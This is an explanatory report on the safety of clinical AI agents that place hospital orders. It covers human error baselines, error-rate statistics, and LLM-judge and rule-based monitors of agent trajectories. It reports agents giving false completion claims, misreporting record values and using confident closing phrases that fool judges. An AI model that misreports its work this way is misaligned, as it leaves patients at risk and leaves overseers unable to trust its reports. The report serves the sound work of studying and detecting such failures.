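The results on predictability matter most to a hospital that wants clinicians to check only the orders an agent is unsure about. For this to work, the agent must be more confident when it is right than when it is wrong. Rabanser and colleagues measure how often an agent is more confident in a random success than in a random failure, so guessing would score 0.5. The most accurate agent on the leaderboard, which completes 80.0% of tasks, scores only 0.54, so its stated confidence would be almost useless for choosing which orders to check.

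Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of the overall score because an average can hide rare disasters. An agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% would still have a high average.

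## How rare errors must be, and how many tests can show it

Jiang and colleagues scored MedAgentBench on single attempts because one wrong action can seriously harm a patient. Hospitals still need a standard that can be met, and requiring zero errors would disqualify every clinician, every agent and the ordering software already in use. The obvious starting point is how often people get orders wrong.

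### Orders for the wrong patient

The best figures on human error are for wrong-patient orders, because a search of the record system's logs can find many of them. The search, called retract-and-reorder, finds orders that a clinician cancels within 10 minutes and then places for a different patient within the next 10. Adelman, Kalkut and colleagues (2013), in *Understanding and preventing wrong-patient electronic orders*, checked 223 of these events and confirmed that 170 (76.2%) were wrong-patient orders. They estimated from the 2009 records of four hospitals that clinicians had placed 5,246 orders for the wrong patient that year.

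Columbia University's *Our Impact* gives the rate of orders placed for the wrong patient as 58 per 100,000. About one in six clinicians placed such an order during the year, and one in 37 inpatients had an order meant for someone else. Voluntary reports had suggested only nine such orders per hospital per year.

Later studies found similar rates. Spector, Grauer and colleagues (2026), in *A framework for developing, validating, and utilizing automated measures of order errors*, counted 11,537 wrong-patient events among 21.4 million orders at a large health system in 2018, or about 54 per 100,000. A randomised trial, *Effect of Restriction of the Number of Concurrently Open Records* (2019), tested whether limiting clinicians to one open chart instead of four would reduce these errors. It did not reduce them. The rate was 90.7 per 100,000 ordering sessions with a limit of one chart and 88.0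 with a limit of four. Rates differed far more by setting, at about 8 per 100,000 sessions in outpatient clinics and 185 among inpatients.

Retract-and-reorder finds only errors that the clinician noticed and quickly corrected. Kneifati-Hayek, Geist and colleagues (2023), in *Retrospective cohort study of wrong-patient imaging order errors*, looked for the errors it misses among 293,039 orders for scans that involve radiation. They found 148 near misses and three cases in which the wrong patient received radiation, so about 2% of the known errors reached a patient. The three cases came from a state reporting system, and the true number could be higher.

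These rates are a poor guide to how often an agent will make the same error. In interviews soon after the event, clinicians blamed interruptions for 80.6% of their wrong-patient orders, and interruptions such as phone calls do not distract an agent. The search, as Spector and colleagues describe it, also excludes computer-generated orders, so a hospital would have to change it before using it on an agent. Even with those orders included, an agent that never withdrew its mistaken orders would appear to make no mistakes.

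### Prescribing errors

Studies in which pharmacists read prescriptions find far more errors, because they count any wrong drug, dose, route or timing. In British hospitals, *Prevalence and Causes of Prescribing Errors* found errors in 3,364 of 44,726 prescribed items, or 7.5%. Seniority made little difference, since consultants still got 6.3% wrong. For British general practice, *Examining variations in prescribing safety in UK general practice* cites a clinically important error in one item in 20 and a serious error in one in 550. *Global Prevalence and Associated Factors of Medication Errors in Hospitalized Pediatric Patients* pooled 35 studies of children in hospital and found an average of 28%, but the studies differed so much that this average is hard to interpret.

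Most of these errors do no lasting damage. *Short- and long-term effects of an electronic medication management system* (Westbrook, Li and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 35,260 drug orders at an Australian children's hospital that was moving from paper to electronic prescribing. Clinical errors fell from 14.5 per 100 orders on paper to 11.7 a year after the change. Over the whole study, reviewers judged that 27% of the errors could have caused harm that needed treatment, and that 25 errors, or one per 1,400 orders, could have killed the patient. Errors linked to actual harm were rarer than potentially harmful ones, at about 1.5 per 1,000 orders in the parts of the study that measured harm.

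Electronic ordering can remove some errors and introduce others. *Effects of Two Commercial Electronic Prescribing Systems on Prescribing Error Rates* (Westbrook, Reckmann and colleagues, 2012) compared errors before and after two Sydney hospitals replaced paper charts. Total errors per admission fell by 57–66% on the three wards that switched, and serious errors fell by 44%. But most of the overall drop was in unclear or incomplete orders. Clinical errors, such as wrong doses, did not fall significantly on any of the wards and rose on one. The new software's design contributed to about 35% of the remaining errors.

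These new errors persisted as staff became familiar with the system. In *Longitudinal study of the manifestations and mechanisms of technology-related prescribing errors*, Raban, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2024) followed the children's hospital for four years and counted technology-related errors that could cause at least moderate harm. The rate was 1.47 per 100 orders just after the launch, 0.87 a year later and 1.11 after four years. The four-year rate was not significantly different from the rate just after the launch.

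### Why benchmark failures are not comparable

The 7.5% error rate in British hospitals and GPT-5.5's 53.7% failure rate on PhysicianBench measure different things, so they don't show that the model is seven times worse than a doctor. The hospital study counted errors per prescribed item, and most of those items were presumably routine. PhysicianBench scores whole specialist cases, and an agent can fail a case because its monitoring plan is incomplete, even if it gets no prescription wrong.

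Other differences favour the agent. Benchmarks often supply the codes it needs, and nobody interrupts it. Counting errors per order can also miss omitted orders, which are a common failure for agents.

A user test of prescribing software is a closer human comparison, because the participants worked through set cases. In *Comparing safety, performance and user perceptions of a patient-specific indication-based prescribing tool*, prescribers made errors in 34 of 120 orders when they worked in the usual way and in 8 of 120 when they used a new tool. So people can also do badly on test cases, and their software greatly affects the result. A fair comparison would give clinicians and agents the same cases and mark both the same way.

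### Three standards a hospital could use

A hospital could ask that an agent do no worse than current practice. The argument is that patients already face errors, so if an agent made fewer, keeping it out until it was perfect would leave them worse off.

"No worse" is hard to define because human error rates range from about 0.05% to 28%, depending on what the researchers counted, so almost any agent could pass against some baseline. Equal numbers of wrong orders may also do unequal harm. In the study of scans, clinicians withdrew about 50 wrong-patient orders for each one that reached a patient. An agent that never noticed its mistakes might therefore have to make up to 50 times fewer of them to be as safe, unless other staff caught the rest. A hospital should compare the errors that reach patients, type by type. It should also expect the human baseline to change. In a second trial by Adelman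 and colleagues, making clinicians re-enter identifying details before ordering cut the odds of a wrong-patient event by 40%.

Another option is to set a separate maximum error rate for each class of harm, which takes severity into account in a way that a single pass rate does not. Aviation works this way, and Rabanser and colleagues cite the American regulator's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. A hospital might tolerate one needless blood test per 100 orders but only one potentially fatal order per million.

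Someone has to choose the maximum error rate for each class of error, and an error's class depends on the patient as well as the order. A maximum is also of little use if nobody can tell whether the agent is below it, and checking this for the most serious harms would take a very large number of tests.

The third possibility is to forbid the agent from acting unattended wherever the harm could be severe and irreversible. The agent could record a blood pressure by itself, but a person would have to approve a potassium order. The advantage of this rule is that a hospital can apply it without knowing the agent's error rate.

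However, because a dose is irreversible, a strict reading of the rule would cover a large share of drug orders, so the agent would save clinicians less time. Waiting for approval can also delay urgent treatment. How well the rule protects patients depends on how well people review the drafts.

For dangerous drugs, the third standard is the only one a hospital could responsibly adopt now, because the evidence needed for the other two does not exist. Ceilings make more sense for writes that can do little harm, where a hospital can reasonably learn the error rate from use.

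### What small error rates add up to

An agent that gets 99.9% of its orders right and places 1,000 a day will enter one wrong order a day on average. Only about 37% of its days will be free of errors (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰). Spector and colleagues studied a health system that handled about 58,600 orders a day, where the same error rate would mean about 59 wrong orders daily.

Clinicians already choose the right patient for more than 99.9% of orders. The remaining errors still amount to roughly 600,000 orders a year in the United States, according to *Automated search methods for identifying wrong patient order entry* (Garrod, Fox and Rutter, 2023).

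Errors also accumulate within a task. If an agent gets each step right with probability *q*, and the steps are independent, its probability of completing *N* steps without an error is *q*ᴺ. The table applies this to 27 steps, the average on PhysicianBench.

| Steps right | 27-step tasks without an error |
|---|---|
| 97% | 44% |
| 99% | 76% |
| 99.9% | 97.3% |
| 99.99% | 99.7% |

GPT-5.5's single-attempt success rate of 46.3% corresponds to a success rate of about 97.2% per step, so an agent can get nearly every step right and still fail most of its tasks.

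Real steps are not independent. An agent that searches under the wrong code may notice the empty result and try again, in which case the error does no damage. Errors also cluster, since an agent that starts with the wrong patient number will probably get every later step wrong too. If 1% of steps go wrong on average, the share of error-free 27-step tasks could be anywhere from 73%, if no task contains more than one error, to 99%, if all the errors fall in 1% of the tasks, which then go wrong at every step. The 76% from the simple formula is therefore close to the worst case.

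### The rule of three

Suppose an agent passes *n* independent tests without a failure. Its true failure rate, *p*, could still be above zero, because it may have been lucky. The chance of a clean run is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To get an upper limit with 95% confidence, find the failure rate at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

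*p* ≈ 3/*n*

By the statistical rule of three, an agent that passes 300 tests without a failure probably has a failure rate below 3/300, or 1%. The tests don't show that the rate is far below 1%, because an agent that failed 0.5% of the time would still pass all 300 about 22% of the time.

| Failure rate to rule out | Tests needed with no failures | Tests needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 |
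| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 |
| 58 in 100,000, the 2009 wrong-patient rate | 5,200 | 8,200 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3,000,000 | 4,700,000 |

The last column uses the same reasoning, but allows for one failure, which raises the 3 in the formula to about 4.7.

No model in the published comparisons has passed all 300 MedAgentBench tasks. Even a perfect score would not support a 1% upper limit on the rate of wrong doses, because *n* includes only tests in which the agent could have made that error. By Ghafouri's count, just three of the tasks require a medication order. The approximation is inaccurate for so few tests, and the exact formula gives an upper limit of 63% if the agent makes no dosing errors in those three.

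An agent that drafted 1,000 orders a day for clinicians to sign would reach 30,000 in a month, but knowing which orders were wrong is harder. In Westbrook and colleagues' 2022 trial, there was evidence that staff had detected only 17.3% of prescribing errors a year after the electronic system was introduced. If staff noticed an agent's errors at the same rate, 30,000 orders without a reported error would be equivalent to only about 5,200 thoroughly checked ones. The upper limit on the error rate would then be about 1 in 1,700, not 1 in 10,000. A smaller sample that pharmacists check thoroughly may therefore be better evidence than a month of orders with no reported errors.

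### When the limit is too low

The rule of three assumes that the tests are independent, and benchmark tasks seldom are. MedAgentBench, for instance, has ten kinds of task, with thirty near copies of each. An agent that completes one potassium task correctly will probably get the others right too, so the thirtieth success adds less evidence than the first.

A standard correction replaces *n* with an effective number of tests:

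effective *n* = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

Here *m* is the number of tasks of each kind, and ρ is the correlation between the results of tasks of the same kind. If ρ is 0, every task is independent. If ρ is 0.1, the 300 tasks are worth about 77 independent ones, and a run with no failures shows a failure rate below about 4%, not 1%. If ρ is 1, the agent passes or fails all thirty tasks of a kind together, so there are effectively ten tests and the limit is about 26%. For the same reason, running the same few tasks thousands of times gives a very precise failure rate only for those tasks.

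The limit also applies only to patients like those in the tests. Suppose an agent gives the wrong potassium dose to every dialysis patient and the right dose to everyone else. If one test patient in 1,000 is on dialysis, the agent has about a 74% chance of passing 300 tests without a failure. On a kidney ward where one patient in five is on dialysis, it would get 20% of its potassium orders wrong. Human error rates also vary by setting, with the rate of wrong-patient orders differing twentyfold between clinics and hospital wards. A hospital should therefore set a separate limit and run separate tests for each group of patients in which it expects the agent to behave differently.

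Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) argue in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that a reliability claim must be based on test results for the exact configuration in use. After a change to the model, the prompt, a tool or the workflow, the affected parts need retesting. A hospital whose supplier replaced the model every three months would have to repeat a 30,000-case test four times a year.

That may be too strict for a small change, such as a corrected label in one tool. But a short retest can only rule out a large deterioration. If an update raised the rate of fatal errors from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, the new version would still pass all 300 of 300 independent tests about three times out of four. A hospital can avoid some of this work by keeping the old version for as long as the supplier supports it, but it would miss improvements in the meantime.

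### The same mistake in many hospitals

Errors are correlated when one makes another more likely. A clinician who misremembers a dose puts their own patients at risk, but the doctor on the next ward will probably remember it correctly. If hundreds of hospitals use the same model and it has learned the wrong dose, patients at all of them can be given that dose.

Suppose a model gets a dose wrong for patients with one uncommon condition, and 500 hospitals using the model each treat two such patients a month. That makes 1,000 wrong orders a month. The average error rate could still be very low, because these patients account for a tiny share of all orders.

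Ordering software can already spread errors in this way. Raban and colleagues include mistakes in pre-programmed orders among the causes of technology-related errors, and a wrong dose in one such order can affect every prescriber who selects it. A pharmacist can read through a list of pre-programmed orders and correct it, but a model has no such list, so someone has to find the mistake by testing the model on the right kind of patient or by noticing the wrong orders.

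A checker is also less useful when its errors are correlated with the agent's. If an agent gets 1% of orders wrong and an independent checker misses 1% of those, only 1 in 10,000 orders is both wrong and missed. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model often failed together, so their error rates can't simply be multiplied. In the worst case, the checker makes all the same errors as the agent and catches none of them, so the rate stays at 1 in 100. A checker built on a different model may help, but two models can still learn the same mistake from similar training data.

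Sharing a model has advantages too. One correction can fix a problem at every hospital, and hospitals can pool their tests. If 100 hospitals each ran 300 different cases without a failure, together they would have the 30,000 cases needed to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 10,000. Pooling works only if the hospitals all use the same version with the same prompts and tools, and if the cases are sufficiently independent.

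Pooling reports of wrong orders matters for the same reason. In the uncommon-condition example, each hospital would see two wrong doses a month, which its staff could easily mistake for isolated slips.

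## Detecting wrong orders

A check compares an order with other information, so it can only find errors that conflict with that information. The program around the agent compares a request with the expected format, and the record server compares it with the FHIR standard. Other software can compare it with the patient's results, and a second language model can read the agent's whole trajectory. Staff or software can also review the logs after the order has taken effect.

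### Format checks and server validation

Format checks catch the fewest wrong orders. MedAgentBench's JSON check tests whether an order is readable, so it passes a mistaken order for 300 mEq of potassium as well as a correct one for 30.

According to HL7, a FHIR server can check a resource's structure, how often each field appears, the type of each value, whether the codes are valid, and rules that link one field to another. It can also apply a profile, which is a stricter version of the standard for a particular country or use. The standard does not cover duplicate orders, references to patients who don't exist, or the sender's authority, so the server's owner has to add rules for these.

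A program can ask for these checks before it sends the real order. FHIR calls the operation `$validate`:

```
POST /MedicationRequest/$validate
{ ...the proposed order... }
```

If the order names no patient, a simplified reply might be:

```
{
  "resourceType": "OperationOutcome",
  "issue": [{
    "severity": "error",
    "code": "required",
    "expression": ["MedicationRequest.subject"]
  }]
}
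```

The agent's software has to read this reply in full. According to HL7's *Operation-resource-validate*, the server returns the code 200, "OK", whether or not the order is valid, so a program that checked only the code would approve every order. Passing validation also doesn't guarantee that the server will accept the real order.

An OperationOutcome reports problems with the request. HL7's *Resource OperationOutcome* assigns clinical problems to a separate resource, the DetectedIssue. If a hospital programs its server to refuse potassium orders when the patient's potassium is already high, the agent may get an OperationOutcome that reports the refusal and a DetectedIssue that gives the reason. Without such rules, validation would probably find none of the errors in Ghafouri's catalogue.

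HL7 warns that full validation can be too slow for a working system, and that one unexpected value can cause the loss of everything else in the resource. These drawbacks matter less for an agent, which can correct its order and send it again. A hospital could therefore validate an agent's writes strictly and data imported from older systems more leniently.

### Rules that compare an order with the record

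Software needs the patient's results and a dosing rule to detect a wrong dose. Ghafouri wrote such a checker for MedAgentBench. It tests whether the agent used the right patient number, retrieved the required laboratory result before ordering, and calculated the dose correctly. It also tests whether the values the agent reports appear in the server's replies, and whether the agent submitted every order it claims to have placed. If the agent orders nothing, the checker looks for the laboratory result that would justify this.

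Rules are fast and give consistent results, but they catch only the kinds of errors their author thought of. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, tested eight rules on a simulated support desk that issues refunds. They caught every error of four types and none of the other two, partly because no rule required the agent to read the refund policy. Mohammadi then added a rule requiring a fixed sequence of steps, which caught all 50 errors of one missed type and raised no false alarms on 100 scripted runs. But when a language model did the work, the new rule flagged 27 of the 47 runs that the original rules had passed. In some of those runs the model may have skipped a step that mattered, but in others it probably just did things in a different order.

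### Testing language models as judges

An LLM judge is a language model that decides whether another model's trajectory was correct and safe. It doesn't need a separate rule for each kind of order, but someone has to measure how often its judgments are correct.

Ghafouri started with 193 correct trajectories, 137 from agents and 56 from scripts, that had passed both MedAgentBench's grading script and the rule checker. Ghafouri altered copies of these to make the catalogue's 416 faulty trajectories and another 60 with a harmless change, such as a different order of fields. Six open-weight models judged all 669 trajectories under eight combinations of evidence and instructions, giving 32,112 verdicts.

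The share of errors that a judge flags, known as recall or sensitivity, is misleading by itself, because a judge that flags everything has a recall of 100%. Ghafouri therefore used Mohammadi's measure, paired discrimination:

Δ = share of faulty copies flagged − share of their correct originals flagged

Δ is the share of faulty copies a judge flags minus the share of originals it flags. It is 1 if the judge flags every faulty copy and no originals, and 0 if it flags both at the same rate. A judge that flags 60 of 100 faulty copies and 55 of their 100 originals has a recall of 60% but a Δ of only 0.05.

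### Errors that leave the text unchanged

Suppose an agent orders 300 mEq of potassium instead of 30 and then reports, "I have ordered oral potassium and a repeat test for 8 a.m." A run with the correct dose ends with the same report. A judge that reads only the request and the final answer is therefore equally likely to flag either run, so its expected Δ is zero. A better model or prompt can't change this. The judge needs to see more of the trajectory or check the record.

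A judge that sees only the task and the final answer can have high recall even when it can't distinguish errors from correct work. Under these conditions, Ghafouri's judges flagged 89% of the 12 most severe errors. But all 12 belong to types that never change the final answer, so the judges would have flagged the correct originals just as often. They flagged 56% of all 193 correct trajectories.

Mohammadi found the same pattern on the support desk. A 14-billion-parameter judge that saw only the customer's request and the agent's reply had a recall of 34–76% on four types of error that left the reply unchanged. Its Δ was zero for each type, so the recall measured only how often the judge flagged ordinary replies. Two months later, the same model and prompt on newer software had a recall of 20–26% on the same errors, and Δ was still zero.

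### What evidence a judge needs

The next table shows how Ghafouri's six judges did on average as they received more of the trajectory, with instructions to examine each step.

| Evidence | Δ when the final answer was unchanged | Δ when the error changed it | Correct trajectories flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task and final answer | −0.01 | 0.00 | 54% |
| Plus the agent's requests | 0.46 | 0.16 | 39% |
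| Plus the server's replies | 0.81 | 0.68 | 7% |
| Plus the agent's reasoning | 0.81 | 0.59 | 6% |

The top row is zero even for errors that changed the final answer. If an agent reports a potassium level of 3.8 when the record has 3.2, the judge has no basis for flagging the error unless it can see the laboratory result.

Including the server's replies reduced false alarms the most. Judges flagged 39% of correct trajectories without the replies and 7% with them. A judge shown an order for 30 mEq but not the potassium level can't tell whether the dose is right. Changing the instructions had much less effect, moving Δ by at most 0.10. With the full trajectory, Δ was 0.75 over all the errors.

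Adding the agent's reasoning to the judge's input did not help overall, and it lowered Δ for misreported values by 0.18. This is probably because the judge gives more weight to the agent's account than to the record. *AgentRewardBench* (2025) describes a similar failure on web tasks, where a judge repeated the agent's false claim that it had applied a filter and then accepted the run. A hospital should probably give a judge the agent's requests and the server's replies, but not the agent's reasoning.

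### Which detector finds which error

Ghafouri compared three kinds of detector on the same errors. The grading script has the reference answers, which a hospital would not have. The judges received the full trajectory. The table gives the percentage of errors each detector caught.

| Error | Grading script | Rule checker | Average judge | Majority of judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong patient | 100 | 100 | 98 | 100 |
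| Dose magnitude | 100 | 100 | 93 | 100 |
| Unit swap | 100 | 30 | 99 | 100 |
| Ignored observation | 100 | 100 | 78 | 85 |
| Skipped precondition | 0 | 100 | 95 | 95 |
| Hallucinated observation | 100 | 70 | 49 | 35 |
| False completion | 100 | 100 | 80 | 90 |
| Wrong code | 100 | 0 | 95 | 100 |
| All 416 errors | 91 | 71 | 84 | 87 |

The grading script accepted all 38 trajectories in which the agent skipped a laboratory check, because it examines only the orders and the final answer. The rule checker caught all 38 but none of the 60 wrong codes. It probably missed the codes because of the rules Ghafouri chose to write, since MedAgentBench supplies the right code in the task and a simple comparison would detect a different one. In a hospital, a clinician might ask for "a potassium level tomorrow" without giving a code, and a judge would then be more useful than a comparison.

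Hallucinated observations, in which the agent misreports a value from the record, were the hardest errors for the judges to detect. Ghafouri read 40 verdicts in which a judge called a faulty trajectory safe. In nine of them, the judge noticed that the reported value contradicted the record but did not count this as an error. A clearer instruction might fix these nine cases. Voting made hallucinated observations even harder to detect, because a majority vote discards every error that only one or two judges notice.

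The rule checker and a majority of judges together caught 97% of the errors. For seven of the eight error types, one of the two caught every error, so the 3% they missed must all be misreported values. They missed roughly one in five of the 60 misreported values, and an error of this kind could lead a doctor to treat a patient based on a false result.

MedGemma 27B, a medically tuned version of Gemma 3 27B, was not a better judge than the general model, with a Δ of 0.73 against 0.81. It also missed four of the nine tenfold overdoses, while the other five judges caught all nine. Nine cases are too few to estimate how often it would miss an overdose in practice, but tenfold overdoses are the errors a hospital would most expect a medical model to recognise.

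### Errors that the record supports

The errors in Ghafouri's study conflict with the task or with something else in the trajectory. An error is much harder to detect when it agrees with false information in the patient's record.

*Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows* (Eminovic, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) tested this with six models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1-Sol. The agents wrote communication summaries, drafts for cancer case meetings and follow-up statuses in a simulated radiology department. In 43 of the 91 task versions, one document contained a plausible false statement. For example, a transfer letter put a collapsed lung on the wrong side.

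With only basic permission and format checks, 19.4% of runs recorded at least one severe error. Adding eleven rules, such as checking that a cited report existed and was current, lowered this to 16.7%, though the difference could be due to chance. Adding a language model that checked each entry against the documents lowered it further to 13.2%, so the two layers together cut the rate by only about a third.

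The agents had usually read the misleading document, and 58% of their severe false statements in those versions cited it as the source. A checker that only tests whether an entry has a source would pass these statements. When Eminovic and colleagues replaced the checker, the small model Gemma-4-31B, with Claude Sonnet 5.5 for two of the agents, severe errors did not fall further. This suggests that the misleading evidence was more of a problem than the checker's ability. It may be better to look for disagreements between documents and send those to a person.

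About two-thirds of the checks' objections were also wrong. The agents could revise and resubmit, so these objections did not measurably reduce the share of tasks the agents completed. In 41 of the 170 runs with at least one correct objection, a severe error still reached the record, in some cases because the agent deleted the disputed claim and resubmitted the rest of the misleading content.

### Missing orders and missing facts

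An omission gives a judge no text to examine. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) measured how much this matters for clinical notes written from recorded consultations. They made 500 pairs, each with one correct note and one that omitted, added or altered a fact. Their measure is the chance that a judge scores the faulty note below the correct one. Guessing gives 0.5 on this measure, compared with 0 on Ghafouri's Δ.

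Eight versions of a judge scored 0.79–0.94 at detecting added or altered facts but 0.50–0.63 at detecting omissions. Changing the wording, asking for a score instead of a verdict, and averaging eight answers did not make the judges usable on single notes. It helped to have the model list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note. The most sensitive version of this method found 36.9% of the omissions and flagged 6.2% of the correct notes.

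Ghafouri's judges did much better, catching 80% of false completions on average even though the order was missing. MedAgentBench tasks specify what the agent should order, so the judge already has a list to check against. In longer cases, such as those in PhysicianBench, the agent has to decide what the patient needs. A program could apply the method of Fox and colleagues to these cases by listing every order mentioned in the agent's note and searching the server for each one. This would catch the common failure in which the agent describes an order but never places it, though it would miss any order the agent should have placed but never thought of.

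### Review after the fact

A check can run before each write or after the agent has finished. Mohammadi's 14-billion-parameter judge took about 10 seconds per trajectory on one workstation, so it would delay most orders very little. But a check on the first order can't establish whether the second will follow, so omissions and false completions can be detected only at the end. In the radiology study, 55% of the severe errors arose when the agent reported that it had completed the task. A hospital would therefore need checks at both points, since the first order may already have taken effect by the time the agent finishes.

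Reviewing logs can show which errors keep recurring, even when it is too late to stop an order. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) compared ways of finding false completions in 9,876 customer-service runs. Five judge models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, did poorly under every prompt. Advani scored them by the chance that a judge rates a random false completion as more suspicious than a random real success. The best judge scored 0.65, and guessing would score 0.5. The judges tended to accept a run as successful when the agent closed with confident phrases such as "successfully updated".

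A simple statistical program that weighs words and word pairs scored 0.83 on tasks it had not seen in training. Such programs found four to eight times as many false completions as the best judge when the same number of runs were sent for human review. A hospital would need many of its own runs with known outcomes to train one, and the program might learn an agent's phrasing habits that change with the next model.

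Ghafouri's rule checker uses a more direct method for orders. It compared the orders the agent claimed to have sent with those it had sent, and caught all 60 false completions. Advani's programs are more useful when no such comparison is possible, such as when an agent reports that it phoned a pharmacy.

### How many warnings are real

Two-thirds of the trajectories that Ghafouri's judges read contained an error. In a hospital, most trajectories would be correct, so even a small false-alarm rate could produce more false warnings than real ones.

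Suppose that 1% of trajectories are faulty. Gemma 3 27B flagged 85% of the faulty copies and, judging by the published results, five of the 193 correct originals, or 2.6%. Out of 10,000 trajectories:

- 100 are faulty, and the judge flags 85 of them.
- 9,900 are correct, and the judge flags about 257 of them.

Only 85 of the 342 warnings, or 25%, are real. In general, for a fault rate *p*, a sensitivity *s* and a false-alarm rate *f*:

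share of warnings that are real = *sp* / (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

As an agent makes fewer errors, a smaller share of the same judge's warnings are correct. When 5% of trajectories are faulty, 63% of the warnings are correct, but only about 3% are when 0.1% of trajectories are faulty.

The 25% is uncertain because it depends on five false alarms. If the 193 trajectories were independent, the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be from about 0.8% to 6%, and the share of warnings that are real from about one in two to one in eight.

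The last column of this table shows the formula's result for each of the six judges. It shows a range where rounding in the published false-alarm rate affects the result.

| Judge | Δ | Faulty copies flagged | Correct originals flagged | Real warnings if 1% are faulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.81 | 85% | 3% | 25% |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.81 | 89% | 5% | 15–16% |
| gpt-oss 120B | 0.77 | 96% | 14% | 6% |
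| MedGemma 27B | 0.73 | 78% | 3% | 20–23% |
| gpt-oss 20B | 0.69 | 71% | 1% | 41–58% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.67 | 87% | 13% | 6% |

Warnings from gpt-oss 20B were the most likely to be correct, but it missed the most errors. The judge gpt-oss 120B had the opposite problem. The choice between them depends on what happens after a warning. At a hospital with 1,000 trajectories a day, 1% of them faulty, Gemma 3 27B would raise about 34 warnings. Reviewing them would be a good use of a pharmacist's time, because they would include eight or nine of the ten faulty trajectories. But if each warning automatically stopped the agent's order, the judge would hold up about 26 correct orders a day.

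The same calculation isn't possible for the combination that caught 97% of the errors, because the rule checker's false-alarm rate on real work is unknown. Ghafouri used only originals that had passed the checker, so it could not raise a false alarm on any of them.

### Injected and natural errors

An agent's own errors may differ from those injected to test what a detector can catch. A quarter of Ghafouri's unmodified runs broke at least one of the checker's rules, but the study doesn't report the judges' results on these runs, so the 97% applies only to injected errors.

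On the support desk, natural errors were harder to detect than injected ones. Mohammadi had a language model handle 60 requests, and 13 went wrong, as judged by the rules or the outcome, all because the agent stopped too early. A judge that read every step flagged six of the 13, compared with 44 of 50 injected early stops. In the cases it missed, the agent had looked up the order and then written a reply that sounded like a resolution, a pattern absent from the injected errors. Thirteen cases is a small sample, and the same model was both agent and judge, which may have made the judge more lenient.

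MedAgentBench's tasks are also short, whereas in a PhysicianBench run a judge would have to find one wrong step among many more requests and replies. Each of Ghafouri's faulty copies contains a single error, but a real run can contain several. Several errors might give a judge more clues, or they might make a false account more consistent. Larger commercial models might also judge better than the six open ones.

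A hospital can test its own detectors in the same way, by injecting errors into correct trajectories from the agent it plans to use. It should also have pharmacists label a random sample of unmodified trajectories, including ones that no detector flagged, since otherwise it would not find the errors that every detector misses.

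## When an agent cannot tell whether its order went through

A checker can compare the orders an agent reports with the orders it sent, but this doesn't show whether those orders reached the record. Suppose an agent posts the order for 30 mEq of potassium, and its software reports a timeout after waiting a set time for a reply. The error message is the same whether or not the order is in the record. This is called an ambiguous write. The patient may get a double dose if the agent sends the order again, or no dose if it doesn't.

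The best clinical evidence on how often agents get this wrong comes from MedToolFault, a newer test that reuses MedAgentBench's tasks on a server that executes the agents' writes. MedAgentBench can't measure these errors because it never executes the writes.

### One timeout, three possibilities

The obvious response to a timeout is to search the record for the order. *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) gave agents software tasks in which such a search found nothing. An empty result still leaves three possibilities, shown here for the potassium order.

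| What happened to the first request | Potassium ordered if the agent repeats it | If the agent stops |
|---|---|---|
| It failed for good | 30 mEq | None |
| It is still in progress and will take effect later | 60 mEq | 30 mEq |
| It took effect, but the search doesn't show it yet | 60 mEq | 30 mEq |

Under their rule, a retry is justified only if the agent has proof that the first request had no effect and can't take effect later, or if the server guarantees that a repeat will not create a second order. An agent that retries without either assurance may still get the right result by luck, so counting duplicates alone makes it look safer than it is.

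Whether a double dose or a missing dose is worse depends on the patient and the drug. A patient with healthy kidneys would probably clear the excess from 60 mEq of potassium, and if the first dose never arrived, the morning blood test would show that potassium was still low. A double dose of potassium is the greater danger if the patient's kidneys are failing, whereas a missing dose is worse if the drug is an antibiotic for sepsis. A pharmacist may notice two identical potassium orders but could assume they are intentional, because doctors sometimes order repeated doses.

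### Requests that are safe to repeat

A request is idempotent if repeating it has no further effect. Marking an order "cancelled" is idempotent, because the order stays cancelled if the request is repeated. An ordinary POST request is not idempotent, because the server stores a new order with a new ID each time.

Payment companies and other web services often make it safe to resend a request by using an idempotency key, a unique label that the client attaches to the request. The server does not carry out two requests with the same key. This works only if the client resends the same content with the same key, and only while the server still stores that key.

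The closest thing in FHIR is the conditional create. The agent's software gives the order its own identifier before the first attempt and asks the server to create the order only if no existing one has that identifier. In simplified form:

```
POST /MedicationRequest
If-None-Exist: identifier=agent-orders|7f3a

{ ...the 30 mEq order, with identifier 7f3a... }
```

If the search finds no match, the server creates the order and returns 201. If it finds one match, the server ignores the request and returns 200, as HL7 specifies. If it finds several, the server returns error 412. After a timeout, the agent can send exactly the same request again.

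The search has to be narrow. A search for any potassium order for this patient could match one from last week, and the server would return 200 without creating today's order. According to Google Cloud's *Method*, Google's server accepts only searches by identifier in this header, which rules out this mistake.

HL7 classes conditional creates as being in trial use and does not expect every server to support them, but they are not rare. Microsoft's *REST API capabilities in the FHIR service in Azure Health Data Services* lists them, and in the forum thread *transaction bundle and conditionals* (Zacher, 2022), a member answering a developer's question guessed that most servers already had them. A hospital should still test its own server by sending the same order twice, because web servers generally ignore headers they don't recognise. A server that ignored the conditional-create header would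 return 201 both times and store two orders.

Three other tools look similar but do different jobs.

| Tool | What it does after a timeout | Must servers support it? |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional create (If-None-Exist) | Prevents a second order if the search finds the first | No |
| Version check (If-Match) | Prevents a repeated change from overwriting a newer version | No, since versioning is optional |
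| PUT to an ID that the agent chose | Writes to the same order again instead of creating another | No |
| Request identifier (X-Request-Id) | Helps staff find the request in the logs | No |

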